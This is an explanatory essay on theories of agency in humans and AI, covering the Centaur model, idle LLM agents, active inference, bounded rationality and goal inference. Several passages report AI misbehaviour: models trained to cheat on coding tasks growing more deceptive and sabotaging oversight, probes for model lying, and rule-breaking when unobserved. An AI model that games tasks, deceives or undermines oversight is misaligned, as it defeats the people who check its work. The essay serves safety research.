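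Critics deny that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues ran their own tests and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such failures to the model's lack of built-in human limits. A network that can consult the whole text doesn't need the workarounds that a person with a poor memory has to find.

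*Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* describes another test, in which researchers altered the instructions to see whether Centaur used them. In one version, they removed the instructions and left only the procedure, according to *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* in The Brighter Side of News. In another, they told Centaur to choose option A, and Neuroscience News reports that it failed to process the instruction. The researchers concluded that Centaur had probably learned patterns in the answers without understanding the tasks. Good predictions without instructions would be weak evidence for this, because a participant's earlier choices and winnings reveal a lot about the game. Ignoring an instruction to choose A is stronger evidence, because almost any cooperative participant would follow it.

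Another objection is that accurate prediction cannot identify the process behind a choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that systems with and without cognition could produce the same outputs. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur's method could model any behaviour, including behaviour no human produced. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, like people, predicted human players in economic games better than artificial ones (64% against 35%). But training on human choices could produce that difference regardless of the process inside the network.

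Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, sorted one model's internal features into 270 groups and used the groups to predict people's brain responses to language better than conventional methods did. They stress that this does not imply biological equivalence. None of this work shows that Centaur has goals, either. Centaur can predict that a player will go after the treasure without pursuing treasure itself.

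### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, studied what language-model agents do without a task. Each agent could write to a memory and message a human operator, who replied only when asked. After each cycle, the program restarted the agent with its own last note. Szeider ran six models from four companies three times each, for ten cycles per run.

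In seven of the 18 runs, the agents invented projects. One designed an algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote code for it and looked for bugs by reasoning through what the code would do. In four runs, they experimented on themselves, for example by predicting their own next action. In the other seven, they wrote philosophically about their own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 invented projects in every run, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophically in all of its runs.

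These models probably learned from much of the same human writing, so the differences between them suggest that later training matters a great deal. However, the experiment is weaker evidence of what agents do spontaneously than its title implies. The prompt gave the agent a role by describing it as "designed for continuous exploration" and telling it to choose something to explore. Szeider also ran the models with little or no randomness in their choice of words, so three similar runs are weaker evidence of a stable tendency than they would be with more randomness. He attributes the patterns to training data and architecture and does not claim that the agents were self-aware.

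### Which safety arguments need a human-like mechanism

A model can forecast how people will react to a new rule if it predicts human behaviour accurately in similar situations. How it makes those predictions matters little until the situations change. The warning that an AI might act out a story about a rogue AI also depends only on the AI imitating its training data. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to that data, and cite an experiment in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour led to a better-behaved assistant.

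Developers might try to detect deception from a network's internal activity by training a probe, a small classifier that reads information from that activity, on passages about human liars. The probe will work on the Assistant only if the network represents the Assistant's lies in a similar way to human lies, though it need not represent them as a brain does. The work on emergent misalignment is encouraging because the same features respond to bad characters in ordinary text and influence the Assistant's behaviour. But a probe for lying could miss the switch from Alice to Bob, because neither of them lies.

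To justify leaving a powerful agent to work unsupervised, a good character must also control both how the agent talks and what it does during long tasks, and it must persist through any later training.

### Would the character survive training on tasks?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can produce agency without human examples. Networks that began with random connections have learned purely by playing to beat any person at chess and Go. Developers now use RL to train language models on tasks such as programming. The more of an agent's ability comes from this training, the less reason there is to expect a character learned from human writing to explain what the agent does.

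Evidence that task training has this effect is limited so far. Marks and colleagues cite studies finding that under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new, but also an experiment in which small models seemed to learn chess skills they had not acquired in pre-training. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. That test looks for openly malicious answers, so a model can pass it and still behave badly while carrying out tasks. The deception and sabotage do not clearly show a move away from human patterns, since people who cheat also deceive, and the feature for dubious characters became more active in the cheating model.

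Marks and colleagues, who work for a company that hopes to give its models a good character, say their impression is that their account did not become less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. They think it could become much less useful as training increases.

In a better test, researchers would give several copies of one pre-trained model different characters, perhaps one scrupulous and another ruthless, then train them all on the same tasks by RL for increasing amounts of time. At each stage, they would give the copies long, unfamiliar jobs in which breaking a rule would help and nobody appeared to be watching. If the scrupulous copies still broke fewer rules after heavy training, and strengthening or weakening the features for their characters still changed what they did, the characters would have survived. If all the copies came to behave alike on these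 jobs, task training would have come to predict their behavior better than character, even if they still sounded different in conversation.

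## Mathematical theories that cover both brains and machines

A language model's learned character is a kind of default, and training on tasks may pull the model away from it. A rat's well-practised habit of seeking a food is also a default, which the rat may or may not override when the food turns bad. Two research programmes offer equations for such behaviour that apply to both cells and software. One is active inference, a theory based on free energy that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed. The other consists of theories of bounded rationality, which start with an ideal maximiser and penalise it for departing from its default.

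### Free energy

Suppose a forager can reach two bushes, only one of which is ripe, and thinks each is equally likely to be the ripe one. Searching the ripe bush yields food 80% of the time, and searching the other yields food 20% of the time. The forager searches the left bush and finds food. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the left bush is ripe is now 80%.

To apply Bayes' rule exactly, an agent has to add up the probability of what it observed over every possible state of the world. This is easy for two bushes and hopeless for a forest. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, explains a cheaper method. The agent considers only beliefs of some manageable kind and adopts the one with the lowest variational free energy:

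$$F(q,x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)-\log p(x)$$

Here $x$ is the observation, $z$ is the hidden state, $q$ is a candidate belief about that state, and $p(z\mid x)$ is the exact answer from Bayes' rule. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(r\|s)=\sum_z r(z)\log\frac{r(z)}{s(z)}$, which measures how badly $s$ approximates $r$ and is zero only when they match. The last term, $-\log p(x)$, is called surprise and is larger for observations the agent thought less probable. The agent can calculate $F$ without knowing $p(z\mid x)$ by using an equivalent formula.

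The forager gave food a probability of 50%, so finding it has a surprise of 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). If the forager kept its 50-50 belief about the bushes, its free energy would be 1.32 bits. Revising the belief to 80% lowers it to 1 bit, the minimum, because free energy is never less than surprise.

An agent cannot make the food less surprising by changing a belief, but it can act so that its future observations surprise it less. Taken alone, this idea has the awkward consequence that an agent would do best to sit in a dark, quiet room, where its predictions would be confirmed.

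### Goals as probabilities

Part of the standard answer is that the agent measures future surprise against a goal distribution $g$, which gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. In Levine's example, a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Any bounded utility function over observations can be written this way, since $\log g(x)$ can equal the utility of $x$ up to an added constant.

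An agent then prefers actions with low expected free energy. For a single future observation, this is

$$G=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(x)\,\|\,g(x)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(z)}\,H\big[p(x\mid z)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

where $Q$ is what the agent predicts if it takes the action. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) defines risk as the difference between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty (entropy, $H$) about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state.

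Now suppose the forager has not yet searched either bush and has time to search only one. It could first climb a rock to see which bush is ripe. Its goal distribution gives probability 0.5 to finding food, 0.1 to finding nothing, and 0.2 to each of the two views from the rock. The table lists the score of each possible next move in bits.

| | Search the left bush | Climb the rock |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted observation | Food 50%, nothing 50% | Ripe on the left 50%, ripe on the right 50% |
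| Risk | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Ambiguity | 0.72 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 1.88 | 1.32 |

Searching has the lower risk, but the forager climbs because a search can fail even at the ripe bush, whereas the view from the rock is unmistakable. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the same total can be calculated as the expected surprise relative to the goal minus the information the agent expects to gain. Searching scores 2.16 − 0.28 = 1.88, and climbing scores 2.32 − 1 = 1.32.

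Climbing is a good decision here because it raises the chance of eating from 50% to 80%. An ordinary utility maximiser that valued food at 1 and no food at 0 would also climb, unless climbing itself reduced its utility by more than 0.3. But it would climb only because it had worked out how the view would improve its later choice. The active-inference forager looks one step ahead and values the information itself. Levine describes this as a substitute for planning that takes less computation.

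A substitute that takes less computation can go wrong. If the goal distribution gave 0.7 to food and 0.1 to each of the other observations, searching would score 1.64 and climbing 2.32. The forager would choose the lower score and search at once, giving up its better chance of a meal. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains that looking further ahead doesn't automatically solve this, because the standard formula scores fixed sequences of actions. "Climb, then search the left bush" finds food only half the time. A better plan is "climb, then search whichever bush is ripe", but a planner can consider it only by representing how its later actions will depend on what it sees.

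### Does active inference add anything to reward maximisation?

Levine's translation between goals and utilities shows that without the information term, active inference would be expected-utility maximisation in different notation, so anything new in its account of choice must come from that term. RL researchers often add a bonus for information by hand to make their agents explore. Advocates of active inference claim that the bonus follows from a deeper principle, that because agents minimise free energy now, they must choose plans that minimise it in the future.

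Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) checked this derivation in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* They extended the definition of free energy to future observations while keeping its essential property, that it never falls below surprise. An agent that minimises the resulting quantity is discouraged from exploring, because it pursues its goals while changing its beliefs as little as possible. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity is there "by construction". They accept its use but dispute the claim that minimising free energy requires it.

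They propose replacing it with the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. This becomes ordinary free energy once an observation arrives, so one objective can serve for both perception and planning. It also rewards information, but it favors states in which observations are less certain. For the forager, that preference cancels the ambiguity term and leaves 1.16 for searching and 1.32 for climbing. The forager would therefore search at once, the opposite of what it would do under the original objective, though both are respectable versions of active inference.

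Defenders of expected free energy derive it another way. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) accepts that it is not a bound on surprise and treats it as a score for whole paths through time. The path with the lowest score is the most likely one in systems whose internal and active states have no random noise. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), such systems will "look as if" they are minimising risk and ambiguity. This gives expected free energy a basis in physics, but a system can look as if it minimises a quantity without calculating it, so the result reveals little about how a brain or an AI makes decisions.

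The theory's generality also makes it hard to refute. *Prediction in action*, a review that tries to give active inference an empirical basis, acknowledges the common complaint that the theory yields few distinctive predictions. Predictive coding, a related theory on which the brain mainly processes errors in its own predictions, is easier to test. *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?*, by Bowman, Collins and colleagues, points out that larger brain responses to expected stimuli than to unexpected ones would count against it. But a brain could respond that way and still choose its actions by expected free energy.

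A more direct test would offer an agent information it can never use. The first forager's goal distribution makes food five times as probable as nothing, so food is worth 2.32 bits more than nothing. The forager should therefore give up about 43 percentage points of its chance of eating in exchange for one bit of useless information. A utility maximiser that cared only about food would give up nothing. Researchers could estimate an animal's or an AI's goal distribution from choices that involve no information, then check whether it gives up as much for useless information as the model predicts. A mismatch would refute that model of the agent but not active inference in general, since a theorist could always propose a different goal distribution.

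### Where does an agent end?

Active inference also requires a way to define which parts of the world belong to the agent. Its advocates use a Markov blanket for this, a set of variables that, once known, makes everything inside it statistically independent of everything outside. They divide an agent's blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects the agent, and active states, through which the agent affects the world.

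In 2013 Friston illustrated this with a simulated soup of interacting particles. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside of a system and traced their blanket, which surrounded them like a cell membrane. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) argues that the membrane depended on his choices. He decided how many particles to put inside, and he counted electrochemical influences but not the simulation's mechanical forces. Most of the interactions were short-range, so the blanket was unsurprisingly close to the particles inside it.

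Bruineberg and colleagues' best example is the knee-jerk reflex. The spinal neurons that make the leg kick can fire because a doctor's hammer strikes the knee or because the patient's brain sends a command. If we know that the neurons fired and then learn that the hammer struck, a command from the brain becomes less likely. The two causes are therefore statistically linked, and the blanket around the brain's command has to include the hammer, even though the hammer is clearly not part of the patient. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics gives no support to Friston blankets.

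Ramstead (2021) replies in *The empire strikes back* that both are ordinary Markov blankets in different mathematical settings, just as the number 1 is the same number in the integers and the reals. Ramstead also regards all scientific models as useful fictions, so a blanket is only a model of a boundary, which researchers can compare with rival models. Ramstead's defence of the mathematics is reasonable, but it accepts much of the criticism, since a useful fiction cannot establish where an agent really ends. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real.

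Ramstead later argued in *One person's modus ponens* (2022) that essentially all systems with enough variables have blankets, as long as the blankets are allowed to leak a little. If so, having a blanket cannot distinguish agents from other complicated systems.

The same difficulty arises for a language-model agent that keeps a file of notes. A researcher can put the file inside the Markov blanket and treat reading it as remembering, or put it outside and treat reading it as perception. Either model may predict the agent's behavior well, so the researcher cannot settle whether the agent's goals depend on the file by drawing a blanket.

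### From habit to maximising in one formula

An ideal maximiser compares every available action, however long that takes. A bounded agent can't afford to, so it relies partly on a default policy $p_0$, the probability with which it would take each action without further thought. It chooses new probabilities $p$ that maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

which is expected utility minus a cost for departing from the default. The number $\beta$ sets how cheap departures are. The best policy is

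$$p(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}p_0(a')\,e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

The other forager is at the fork in the path, and berries have just made it ill. By default it turns left, towards the berries, with probability 0.9 and right, towards the nuts, with probability 0.1. Berries now have a utility of 0 and nuts a utility of 1. At $\beta=1$ the weight for turning right is 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 and the weight for turning left is 0.9, so the forager turns right about 23% of the time. At $\beta=5$ the weight for turning right rises to 14.8, and the forager turns right about 94% of the time.

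At $\beta=1$, turning right 23% of the time is the best policy, even though nuts are better. It scores 0.16, compared with 0.10 for keeping to the default. Always turning right scores −1.30, because it gains 1 in utility but incurs a penalty of 2.30 for departing from the default.

When $\beta$ is zero, the forager acts from pure habit, like Adams's overtrained rats. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the ideal maximiser that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. At values in between, it sometimes takes the option it likes less, which an agent that satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would never do. The formula also has the form of Bayes' rule, which is the main mathematical link with active inference. The default is the prior and $e^{\beta U}$ takes the place of the likelihood, so a bounded agent chooses actions much as a Bayesian forms beliefs.

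Developers use the same trade-off when they train language models by RL and penalise them for diverging from the original model, which serves as the default. If the original model plays a scrupulous character, a strong penalty helps preserve that character. With a weak penalty, whether the model keeps it depends on the rewards.

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a broader version of the idea, called resource-rational analysis, to human thinking. A researcher states the problem that a mind has to solve, lists the procedures it could use and the time and effort each would take, works out which gives the best results for the resources it uses, and compares the prediction with what people do. Some apparent errors then look like reasonable trade-offs. For example, someone who starts from a rough guess and stops adjusting it early may lose little accuracy and save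 a lot of time.

### Why have a default?

The formula takes the default as given. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, explain where it might come from. They borrow the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the best account of some data is the one that takes the least information to state, counting both the account and the corrections it needs. Their agent maximises

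$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\big[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi\mid\pi_0)\big]$$

where $R$ is reward, $\pi$ is what the agent does and $\pi_0$ is its default. $L(\pi\mid\pi_0)$ is the divergence from the default, so $\lambda$ plays the part of $1/\beta$. The new term, $L(\pi_0)$, charges the agent for a complicated default, which therefore has to leave out details that rarely matter.

Moskovitz and colleagues built this agent from two neural networks of the same size that received the same inputs. One produced the default behaviour, and they added noise to its connections to keep it simple. The other could override it. They trained the agent to go to whichever of two places was signalled, with one signalled more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the signal. When they disabled the other network, the agent always went to the more common destination. People with damage to the prefrontal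 cortex make a similar mistake, heading for familiar places when asked to go somewhere new.

The same design reproduced results from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. The default network attended only to the word, as practised readers tend to. The two networks diverged most when the agent had to name the ink colour and the word conflicted with it. The agent was also slowest on those trials, as people are.

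Having a simple default also helped the agent learn. After training on some destinations in a grid of rooms, it found the shortest routes to new destinations in fewer attempts than an agent without the extra penalties. On this account, habits save effort and also store what a family of tasks has in common.

### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

People object that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and they could similarly object here that almost any behaviour is optimal under some cost. The latter is true for a single set of choices. For example, a forager that turns right 23% of the time might have $\beta=1$ and value nuts at 1, have $\beta=0.5$ and value them at 2, or have $\beta=0$ and turn right 23% of the time by default. More generally, setting $U(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$ makes any choice probabilities optimal, as long as the default gives a nonzero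 probability to every action the agent takes.

To meet this objection, a theory has to use the same costs in new situations, where its predictions could fail. For example, if the researchers double the value of the nuts, the first two foragers should turn right 45% of the time and the third should stay at 23%. Hurrying the forager should lower $\beta$ without changing its default. Moskovitz and colleagues can also say that they used one generic agent for several kinds of task and never trained it to match human results. However, they compared mostly qualitative patterns, which a wrong theory can match more easily than exact numbers. Resource-rational analysis needs a similar constraint, because a researcher who is allowed to invent a new cost after every failed prediction will never have to give up the claim that people are optimal.

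### Uses in AI safety

Levine uses both the utility view and active inference to look for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure in an AI. Goals and beliefs need to be measured separately because the same delivery drone could carry a pizza or a bomb, and even a drone with a friendly goal is dangerous if its map puts the delivery address on a motorway.

The strongest result he then presents, a theorem by Richens and Everitt, is stated in terms of utility. Suppose an AI chooses between two drugs, each of which works for only one type of patient, and its known aim is to cure as many patients as possible. Researchers vary the share of type-1 patients and record when the AI changes its choice. If it switches to drug A once a quarter of the patients are type 1, it is treating drug A as three times as effective for type 1 as drug B is for type 2. By repeating this test, researchers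 can recover an approximate causal model from any agent that performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of such changes. But they have to know the agent's utility function first, since they cannot infer both its goals and its beliefs from behaviour alone. Rewriting the goal as a distribution doesn't remove that problem.

In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) propose a design for language models based on predictive theories of the brain. One set of networks predicts the world and a separate set chooses actions, as they think happens throughout the cortex. They object that current training changes a network's predictions in order to change its behaviour. A separate world model might be easier to check for errors, but it would not improve the system's goals, since a system can use an accurate world model to do harm.

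The bounded-rationality formula suggests that safety tests could miss harmful behavior that becomes common only at higher $\beta$. Suppose an AI's default probability of taking a harmful action is 0.1%, and the action has a utility of 1 while the harmless alternative has a utility of 0. At $\beta=1$, the AI takes the harmful action 0.3% of the time, which testers could easily miss. At $\beta=10$, it takes the action 96% of the time, with the same goals and the same default. If longer reasoning raises $\beta$ in real models, a model that behaves well when it answers quickly may behave badly when it has hours to think. Developers can check for this by running the same test with increasing amounts of reasoning and measuring whether rare choices become steadily more common.

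## Agency as separate capacities or as a way of describing systems

Active inference and bounded rationality use the same equations for every agent, from a cell to a language model. Some researchers, however, doubt that agency is one thing that people and machines could share. Some of them divide it into capacities that usually occur together in people but may occur separately in other systems. Others hold that whether a system has goals depends partly on who is describing it and why.

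### Taking agency apart

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked when an AI's goals would lead it to seek power. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he distinguished what a system was selected to do well from what the system itself is trying to achieve. A program could trade shares brilliantly without understanding that its trades affect anyone. Ngo then listed six traits that make an agent's own goals matter for safety:

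- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: its parts work together on the plan it judges best.
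- Flexibility: it changes its plan when circumstances change.

Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. For example, a satnav that reroutes drivers around a traffic jam is slightly consequentialist but is not aware that it exists.

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), a working paper, the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton give a different list of seven dimensions: representing the world and oneself, having goals, assigning expected values to the available behaviours, deciding between them, planning and self-monitoring, learning from mistaken expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A system's scores on the seven make up its "agential profile". A sponge larva scores low because it has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a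 place to settle on a reef. They also count a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust as a modest sort of agent.

Both lists include planning and choosing by expected results. Scale and coherence appear only on Ngo's, while learning and autonomy appear only on Chai and Railton's. The lists differ because Chai and Railton want to know what enables a system to solve problems, while Ngo wants to know which systems would have a use for power. An AI could score highly on all seven of Chai and Railton's dimensions and still have goals that extend only ten minutes ahead. Instrumental convergence would then give it little reason to gather resources. Ngo's list is therefore more useful for safety arguments, although it leaves out autonomy, which affects how much damage an agent can do before anyone steps in.

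The table gives rough judgements of how Ngo's traits apply to four systems. One of them, AlphaZero, is a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

| Trait | Rat | Person | AlphaZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Some: it learns what its own actions produce | High | None: it represents the board but not itself | Can usually say that it is an AI and what it has done |
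| Planning | Short routes and sequences | Minutes to decades | Many moves ahead | Long series of steps, often written out |
| Consequentialism | Strong after light training, weaker after heavy training | Partial: people also follow rules and habits | Nearly complete | Mixed: it pursues results but also follows instructions |
| Scale | Its immediate surroundings | Occasionally the whole world, for centuries | One game | Usually the assigned task |
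| Coherence | Moderate | Moderate: people are often in two minds | High | Varies with the prompt |
| Flexibility | Moderate, and lower for habits | High | High in the game, none outside it | High in familiar kinds of work |

No single ranking of the four systems is possible. AlphaZero is more coherent and more consequentialist than any person, yet it is harmless because its goals do not extend beyond the current game. An AI can therefore plan well without having goals for the distant future. People who plan well can usually also care about the distant future, which makes it easy to expect the same of an AI. A language-model agent that works on a program for a week may likewise have no goal beyond passing the final test.

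Ngo thinks such goals could grow in scope, and he uses people as evidence. Evolution never selected our ancestors for caring about later centuries or other continents, but some people now devote their lives to influencing both. An AI that learned to gather resources in small training tasks might likewise extend that goal to the whole world, though the human case shows only that this is possible.

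Ngo also doubted that agency comes automatically with intelligence. Tasks that people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa, so an AI might do good science before it had anything like human desires. Chai and Railton see a closer connection between agency and intelligence, because a system that acts can check its picture of the world against what happens. Developers have since taught language models to use tools and carry out long tasks, so an AI that only answers questions is still possible but no longer typical.

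### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. For a chess program, you could calculate the physical state of every component in the computer (the physical stance) or work out what its designers built each part to do (the design stance). Neither is practical during a game. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, then ask which move it should make (the intentional stance). If this stance reliably predicts the program's behaviour, then for Dennett there is no further question about whether the program really has goals.

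*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates the idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. We can use this description to infer what bears might do as the climate warms, without knowing what goes on in the bear's head.

Ngo objected that the stance works only if we already know roughly what goals a system is likely to have. We know this for bears and people, but we know little about the likely goals of a network with a trillion adjustable connections.

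Another objection is that agency should be a fact about the system and not about the observer. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test based on how a system processes information. Class I systems react to inputs without memory. Class II systems have memory but always transform information by the same rules. In Class III systems, the rules change as a result of what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues think that only Class III systems can be agents, but that not all of them are.

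The result of their test still depends on how we choose to describe the system. We can treat the changing connections in a brain as changing rules, which puts the brain in Class III, or as part of a large internal state that changes according to the fixed laws of chemistry, which seems to put it in Class II.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues turned something like the intentional stance into a measure of goal-directedness. Their example is a mouse in a maze with some cheese. The mouse is directed towards the cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to get there. A mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score, and one that always takes the single best turn gets the highest.

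In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measurement can be objective, mainly because goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or only an end to its hunger. It may want the cheese now or be content to claim it for later. Many of these goals predict the same moves, and a researcher can always add another condition to a goal.

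When there are two mice and one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids it by assuming that other agents' decisions do not affect the agent's utility. This assumption seriously limits the measure's use for AI agents that work with people and with each other.

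Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter, since two systems could pursue the same goal by completely different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted points and did not pursue anything. Researchers looking for goals in larger networks also usually examine the networks' activity, not their connection strengths.

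The problem of detail is more serious, but it doesn't make every answer subjective. A car's speed depends on what you measure it against, yet its speed relative to the road is a fact. Similarly, "does the mouse want cheese?" has no answer until we list the alternatives. Once we ask whether it wants cheese or just any food, we can feed it cheese until it is full, then offer it cheese and another food and see what it does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful as long as researchers state their assumptions. They prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch how the agents' behaviour develops, but admit that the way people use AI may change faster than the simulations do.

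### Is agency a natural kind?

A natural kind, such as gold, is a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. According to an argument published online in 2026, agency is closer to a category like "weed", which is not a natural kind. The argument's comparison is with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, in which whether someone is the same person as before is just a convenient summary of other facts, such as how their memories and character are connected over time. "Agent" would similarly summarise facts about how a system makes decisions. The summary works well for people, but it may mislead us about systems in which those facts combine differently.

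The argument is mainly against the assumption that a real agent maximises utility, and that people and current AIs are imperfect versions moving towards that ideal. If agency is only a summary, a system could become much more capable without moving towards any such ideal.

One commenter objected that agency is as useful in biology as many other accepted categories, which the argument might also rule out. The same commenter thought the author had confused agency with rationality, since many theories of agency don't mention utility maximisation. The author largely agreed, but replied that people often tacitly assume agents will try to become rational. Another commenter thought that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept for anything that can sense and move, but agreed that the utility maximiser is a drastic simplification.

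A third pointed out that thinking of AIs as goal-driven is useful for imagining how they could go wrong. In reply, the author recalled Leo Szilard's advice to workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that wanted to kick them. This was good safety advice even though uranium doesn't want anything. But uranium isn't affected by how people talk about it, whereas describing AIs as ruthless maximisers may help make language models behave that way.

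Both sides could accept that goals explain some behaviour and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe an unusual case. They would still disagree about whether more capable systems will tend to move towards that case, and deciding what kind of category agency is would not settle that disagreement.

### Three foragers that turn left

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knew what a forager would do in every possible situation could not work out what the forager wants. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people and infers their reward function so that it can help them.

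They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy $\pi$. The observer knows $\pi$ and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R)=\pi$, but many pairs satisfy this condition. For example, three foragers with different pairs could all turn left at the fork in the path.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | How it chooses | Choice |
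|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8 | 6 | Takes the highest | Left |
| Perverse | −8 | −6 | Takes the lowest | Left |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and always turns left | Left |

The perverse forager hates berries more than nuts and reasons so badly that it always gets what it hates most. The same construction works for any agent. If $-p$ is the planner that responds to each reward function as $p$ would respond to its negative, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$. Watching the three foragers for longer would not distinguish them, because they behave identically in every situation.

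When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. The program for the perverse pair is only slightly longer than the one for the perfect pair, because it just adds two minus signs. The program for the indifferent pair needs little more than a description of the agent's behaviour, and no pair that produces the same behaviour can have a much shorter program.

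A realistic account of a person would be longer because it would have to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account has to include such details, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd accounts are nearly as simple as possible, but they only conjecture that realistic ones are not.

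Even if the behaviour is always the same, it matters which account is true when someone acts on the account or when the agent changes. A machine that wrongly took the forager to be perverse would try to help by leading it away from the food it likes. If developers repaired the reasoning of all three foragers without changing their rewards, the perfect one would still turn left, but the perverse one would turn right. A more capable version of an AI could therefore reverse its behaviour without any change in what it wanted.

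People nevertheless routinely infer each other's goals, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they go wrong, and that we did not learn all of these assumptions from observation. Chai and Railton note that behaviour never fully reveals what another person wants, but that people get along well enough anyway. They add that people can base their guesses on their similar bodies and upbringings, which an AI does not share. When we read a goal into an AI's behaviour, we rely on assumptions suited to people.

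We can partly replace those assumptions with knowledge of how developers trained the system. A network selected in training for winning at chess is very unlikely to be a perverse planner whose goal is to lose. But we couldn't tell from the training of Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent whether it wants doors or red things.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even if we know an AI's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do next from its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of helping as many patients as possible recover. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works in its training hospital. In that hospital, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Of those, all recover with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0. The AI then moves to a clinic where a second drug puts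 every patient's blood pressure at that level.

For the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, we know the results. Treatment 1 does better by 50 percentage points, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to its overall advantage. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what happens at that blood pressure. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. Its estimate of treatment 1's advantage, $\Delta$, therefore lies somewhere in the range

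$$0.2-0.6\le\Delta\le 0.2+0.6,$$

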